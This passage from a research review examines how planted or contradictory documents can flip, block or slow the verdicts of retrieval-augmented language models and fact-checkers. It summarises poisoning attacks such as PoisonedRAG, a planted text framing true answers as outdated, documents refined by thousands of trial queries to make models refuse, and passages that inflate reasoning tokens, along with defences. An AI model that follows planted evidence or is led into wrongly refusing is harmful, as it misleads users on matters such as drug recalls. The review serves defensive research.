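The right margin depends on which error does more harm. A missing recall warning can be almost as dangerous as a false denial, so a verifier that checks recalls needs protection against blocked verdicts. A verifier that checks criminal accusations should probably allow more blocked verdicts to avoid false ones.

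An adversary can also reduce n by removing honest reports. With one fewer honest report, it takes one fewer planted source to block or flip the verdict. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, identifies 13 attacks on evidence, some of which remove or alter genuine evidence instead of adding false documents.

### When planted sources equal honest ones

Suppose n sources report the recall and n deny it. The maker may have recalled the batch and an adversary planted the denials, or there may have been no recall and an adversary planted the reports. A verifier that treats all sources alike has the same evidence in both cases, so it must return the same verdict, which can be right in at most one.

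If the verifier also treats r and not-r alike, it cannot give the correct verdict in either world. Swapping r and not-r throughout the evidence changes only which source said what, which the verifier ignores, so the verdict must stay the same. But because the verifier treats r and not-r alike, the swap must also turn "supported" into "refuted" and vice versa, so the verdict can be neither.

When most sources are planted, the verifier may give a wrong verdict with high confidence. Suppose it correctly rejects a recall that three honest sources deny and two planted sources report. It must then also reject a real recall that two honest sources report and three planted sources deny.

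To avoid this limit, the verifier has to give up one of the two symmetries, whatever logic it uses. It can treat sources differently by ranking them, using their track records, detecting copies or checking the drug regulator's list. This works only if the adversary cannot forge whatever distinguishes the better sources.

The verifier can instead treat recall reports differently from denials, for example by issuing a warning whenever any source reports a recall. No number of planted denials would then suppress the warning, but a competitor could trigger one by planting a single false recall report. For a dangerous drug, the risk of false warnings may be acceptable.

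A language model can also choose between the contradictory claims if it learned the answer in training, though its training data probably won't include the recall of a single batch.

### Flipping answers with planted texts

In most experiments on planted evidence, a language model receives all the retrieved documents and settles any contradiction without an explicit rule. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how often such a system gives the answer an adversary chose. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, they planted five false texts written by a language model, and the system retrieved five texts.

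Eight models, including GPT-4, gave the adversary's answer to between 88 and 99 percent of the questions, even though the attacker had no access to the search component. This result tells us little about contradictions, because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. The model rarely saw an honest source. In a more informative test, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the model read:

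| Dataset | One planted | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

The percentages are the share of questions for which PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, gave the false answer. One planted text among five led the model to give the false answer about half the time. Under a majority rule with four honest answers, the verdict would flip only with at least five planted texts.

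This is probably because a genuine text often doesn't answer the question. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about the number of episodes in the fourth season of the television series Chicago Fire. The top-ranked genuine passage, a note about how the programme's ratings were measured, didn't include an episode count. The planted passage did, so the model had only one answer to choose from.

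Su and colleagues tested this explanation by combining one planted passage with a growing number of genuine passages from the same collection. The extra passages barely improved the answers. Passages written to state the right answer directly offset the planted ones, especially when there were many. The n in the margin formula should therefore count only honest sources that answer the question, which may be far fewer than the honest sources retrieved.

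This also limits the value of retrieving more documents. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question, at most a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions. Other simple defences did little better:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rate from 97 to 87 percent on Natural Questions, and by 6 to 12 percentage points on the other datasets.
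- Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because each planted text had its own wording.
- A filter for unnatural text could not separate the planted texts from genuine ones without also discarding many genuine ones.

In Su and colleagues' tests, telling models to use their own judgement when the context seemed misleading helped stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It had little effect on weaker models and sometimes made them worse.

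Zou and colleagues also checked whether the planted texts affected 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. The basic version of the attack changed none of the answers, and a version tuned to the search component changed 0.4 percent. The damage was largely confined to the targeted questions, which fits the view that language models do not explode as classical logic does.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. According to Tan and colleagues, the planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and offers a false one as the latest. A model that accepts the false answer behaves as if the latest statement overrides earlier ones. A verifier that prefers newer sources should therefore take dates from a record that the document's author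 does not control.

### Health questions with conflicting documents

Health questions are a harder test for an adversary because developers train models to resist medical misinformation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. It compared the answers models gave with no document, with one accurate document, with one harmful document written by a person, and with one document that a language model wrote to argue for the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the medical consensus when the question was worded neutrally.

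| Topic | Model | No document | Accurate | Harmful, human-written | Adversarial, strongest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | GPT-4.1 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 | 19.2 |
| COVID-19 | GPT-5 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 | 31.1 |
| Other treatments | GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| Other treatments | GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |

Both models answered most questions correctly without any document, but adding one adversarial document usually made them answer incorrectly. This happened less often on COVID-19 questions, possibly because developers paid special attention to a topic with so much misinformation.

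Adding an accurate document greatly improved accuracy but did not fully offset the adversarial one. For questions about other treatments whose wording leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7 percent of the time with only the strongest type of adversarial document. With an accurate document as well, it was right 39.1 percent of the time when that document came first and 45.0 percent when it came second. A rule that counts sources would be undecided, with one document on each side. Amirshahi and colleagues judged the effect of order small because most of the confidence intervals overlapped.

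With ten passages, the answers usually matched the majority. GPT-4.1 was nearly always right when eight passages were accurate and two were harmful or adversarial. When eight were of the strongest adversarial type and two were accurate, it was right on about 4 percent of the questions about other treatments and 25 percent of those about COVID-19, even with wording that leaned towards the right answer. The majority passages always came first in these sets, so their position may have added to their influence.

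Amirshahi and colleagues also let an automatic ranker choose the ten passages, and on average more than nine were adversarial. GPT-4.1 then answered only 13.0 percent of the neutral questions about other treatments correctly. But the researchers had included six adversarial versions of every accurate document, so more than three quarters of the collection was adversarial. The result shows how a system behaves when an adversary has planted most of its sources, which may be rare in practice.

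The study cannot distinguish flipped verdicts from blocked ones, because it measures only whether an answer's stance matches the consensus. An answer that takes no side counts as a failure, just as a false answer does.

### Blocking an answer with one document

In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov planted one document among millions and counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before the document was planted but not after. The system retrieved five documents per question, so at least four were genuine.

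A program refined each planted document by trial and error, using only the system's replies. With six small open-weight models, these documents stopped the system from answering 28 to 73 percent of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, dataset and search component. The searches almost always retrieved the planted document for its target question and never for another question in the test. The effect was not simply due to the planted document replacing a genuine one.

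Genuine documents were in the majority throughout, so these models did not behave like a majority vote. The planted document only had to make the model treat the question as unanswerable or unsafe, which it could do without contradicting the others.

Shafran and colleagues also tried documents that GPT-4 wrote in ordinary prose, for example saying that details were elusive. When the goal was to get a reply that there was not enough information, these documents blocked 12 to 53 percent of the questions. A note calling the recall reports unconfirmed could therefore have the same effect.

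The refined documents have two weaknesses as an attack. Refining a document took about 5,000 trial queries on average, which an operator could notice, and documents refined for one small model blocked at most 19 percent of the questions on another. The evidence on larger models is limited. Documents refined directly against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked three, one and three out of ten questions, respectively.

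Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, perhaps because they refuse more readily. Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal attracts less suspicion than a wrong answer, since nobody can fact-check it. An operator could watch for blocking by recording how often the system declines to answer, and by repeating the question with each retrieved document left out in turn.

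### Raising the cost of a verdict

An adversary may make a model use more tokens to reach a verdict without changing the verdict itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, planted one passage per question that gave several conflicting figures and made a claim about them that the evidence could not satisfy. Reasoning models repeatedly tried to reconcile the figures. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy on 200 numerical questions from HotpotQA.

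| Model | Tokens without the passage | Tokens with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 50% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 57% | 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 54% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 72% | 81% |

Reasoning tokens increased 5- to 25-fold across this dataset and a second one. Accuracy also rose, probably because the planted passage included the correct figure among the conflicting ones. An operator who monitored only accuracy would miss the attack and might conclude that the system had improved.

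Asking for brief reasoning and filtering the retrieved passages both reduced the cost, but neither restored it to normal. For GPT-5.1, the increase fell from about 7.5 times to between 2.1 and 4.1 times, depending on the defence. A hard limit on reasoning would cap the cost. But if the model reaches the limit before it has an answer, the verifier has to return "undecided", so the attacker can use the limit to block a verdict.

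Formal methods can also be vulnerable to planted contradictions. Each independent contradiction multiplies the number of maximal consistent subsets of the evidence, so a few dozen false documents could make a program that lists every subset run out of time or memory. An operator can limit this by having the program reason only from evidence that bears on the claim, as long as the adversary cannot link its contradictions to that evidence.

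### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers are vulnerable too. When Zou and colleagues ran their attack on 100 claims from FEVER, the system returned the adversary's chosen verdict for 97 percent of them. As in their main experiment, they had planted nearly all the texts the system retrieved.

*Fact2Fiction* (2025) tests fact-checkers that break a claim into smaller claims and investigate each one. The experiment included only AVeriTeC claims that a system had correctly supported or refuted before the attack. With 1 percent of the evidence poisoned, the attack inverted 42.4 percent of one system's verdicts and 46.0 percent of another's. The study counts these inverted verdicts separately from other wrong verdicts, such as "not enough evidence".

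The attack uses the explanations these systems give for their verdicts, which show an adversary what evidence to counter. This is a drawback of explainable verifiers, including those based on argumentation. A public service could give detailed explanations only to users who need to contest a verdict, though that would also make honest mistakes harder to find.

*ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack in which, if a planted passage doesn't produce the desired verdict, a language model examines the evidence that defeated it and writes a new version. A defence that stops a fixed set of false documents may not stop this kind of attack.

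*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that planting evidence often requires more control over sources than an adversary has on the open web, and instead studies attacks through the wording of the claim. But Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents, and their attack needs only a few texts per question. The risk probably depends on the topic. A false page about a famous event would be one among thousands, while a false page about an obscure batch of a drug may be contradicted by only two honest reports.

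*GPE* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps each claim and its correct verdict fixed while increasing the share of poisoned evidence, so any change in accuracy comes from the poisoning and not from harder claims. A designer could use the same method to find how many planted sources it takes to block or flip a particular verifier's verdict.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers to its test questions. NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing chatbots by flooding the web with its articles.

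Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their small test of four chatbots, 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. They argued that such references mostly occur because reliable sources have published little or nothing on a narrow question.

The two percentages do not contradict each other because they come from different questions. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims that the network was known to spread. This is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but not to estimate how often ordinary users encounter it. The smaller academic test cannot rule out a stronger effect on other topics or in other languages.

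A gap in coverage also does not rule out influence by the network. If no honest source addresses a claim, n is zero and the planted document contradicts nothing. Every rule in the first table, even the most cautious, would then accept its claim. An adversary can look for such gaps or create them by inventing an event that nobody else has reason to cover. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to ask the same questions with and without the network's pages in the search results, and compare topics that have much honest coverage with topics that have little.

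A verifier should therefore require a minimum number of independent sources, even when there is no contradiction. This again makes blocking easier, because true claims with only one source would remain undecided.

### Adversaries who know the method

A fair test of a defence assumes that the adversary knows how the defence works. Some of the formal methods have been tested this way far more than others.

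| Method | Evidence against an adversary who knows the method |
|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A proof covers any content in a limited number of passages, for the questions it can certify |
| Belief merging | Proofs show when one source can gain by lying, but not what several planted sources can do |
| Copy detection | Simulations include groups of sources that try to overturn true values |
| ReliabilityRAG | Experiments include an answer worded so that the contradiction detector would miss it |
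| PRA-RAG | A proof limits the shift in the evidence, and experiments use existing attacks |
| Argumentation verifiers | No test with an adversary who adapts to the verifier |
| Four-valued logic with a language model | No test with planted documents |

The proofs apply only if the number of planted sources stays within their limits. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a large share of the evidence would take an attacker too many resources. But PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question. If all five were among the eight passages PRA-RAG retrieves, only one of the 56 possible groups of three would be clean, and the proof needs a majority. Tan and colleagues also say at first that their method does not need clean and poisoned passages to be clearly separated, but their proof later assumes that they are.

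As long as the verifier translates the honest reports correctly, an adversary who knows the purely logical rules gains little beyond what the first table shows. The weak point is the language model that translates, labels or scores the evidence. Researchers could run an attacker like the one in *ADMIT* against ArgRAG or Allen and colleagues' reasoner and count the attempts it needs to make an honest report look like a denial.
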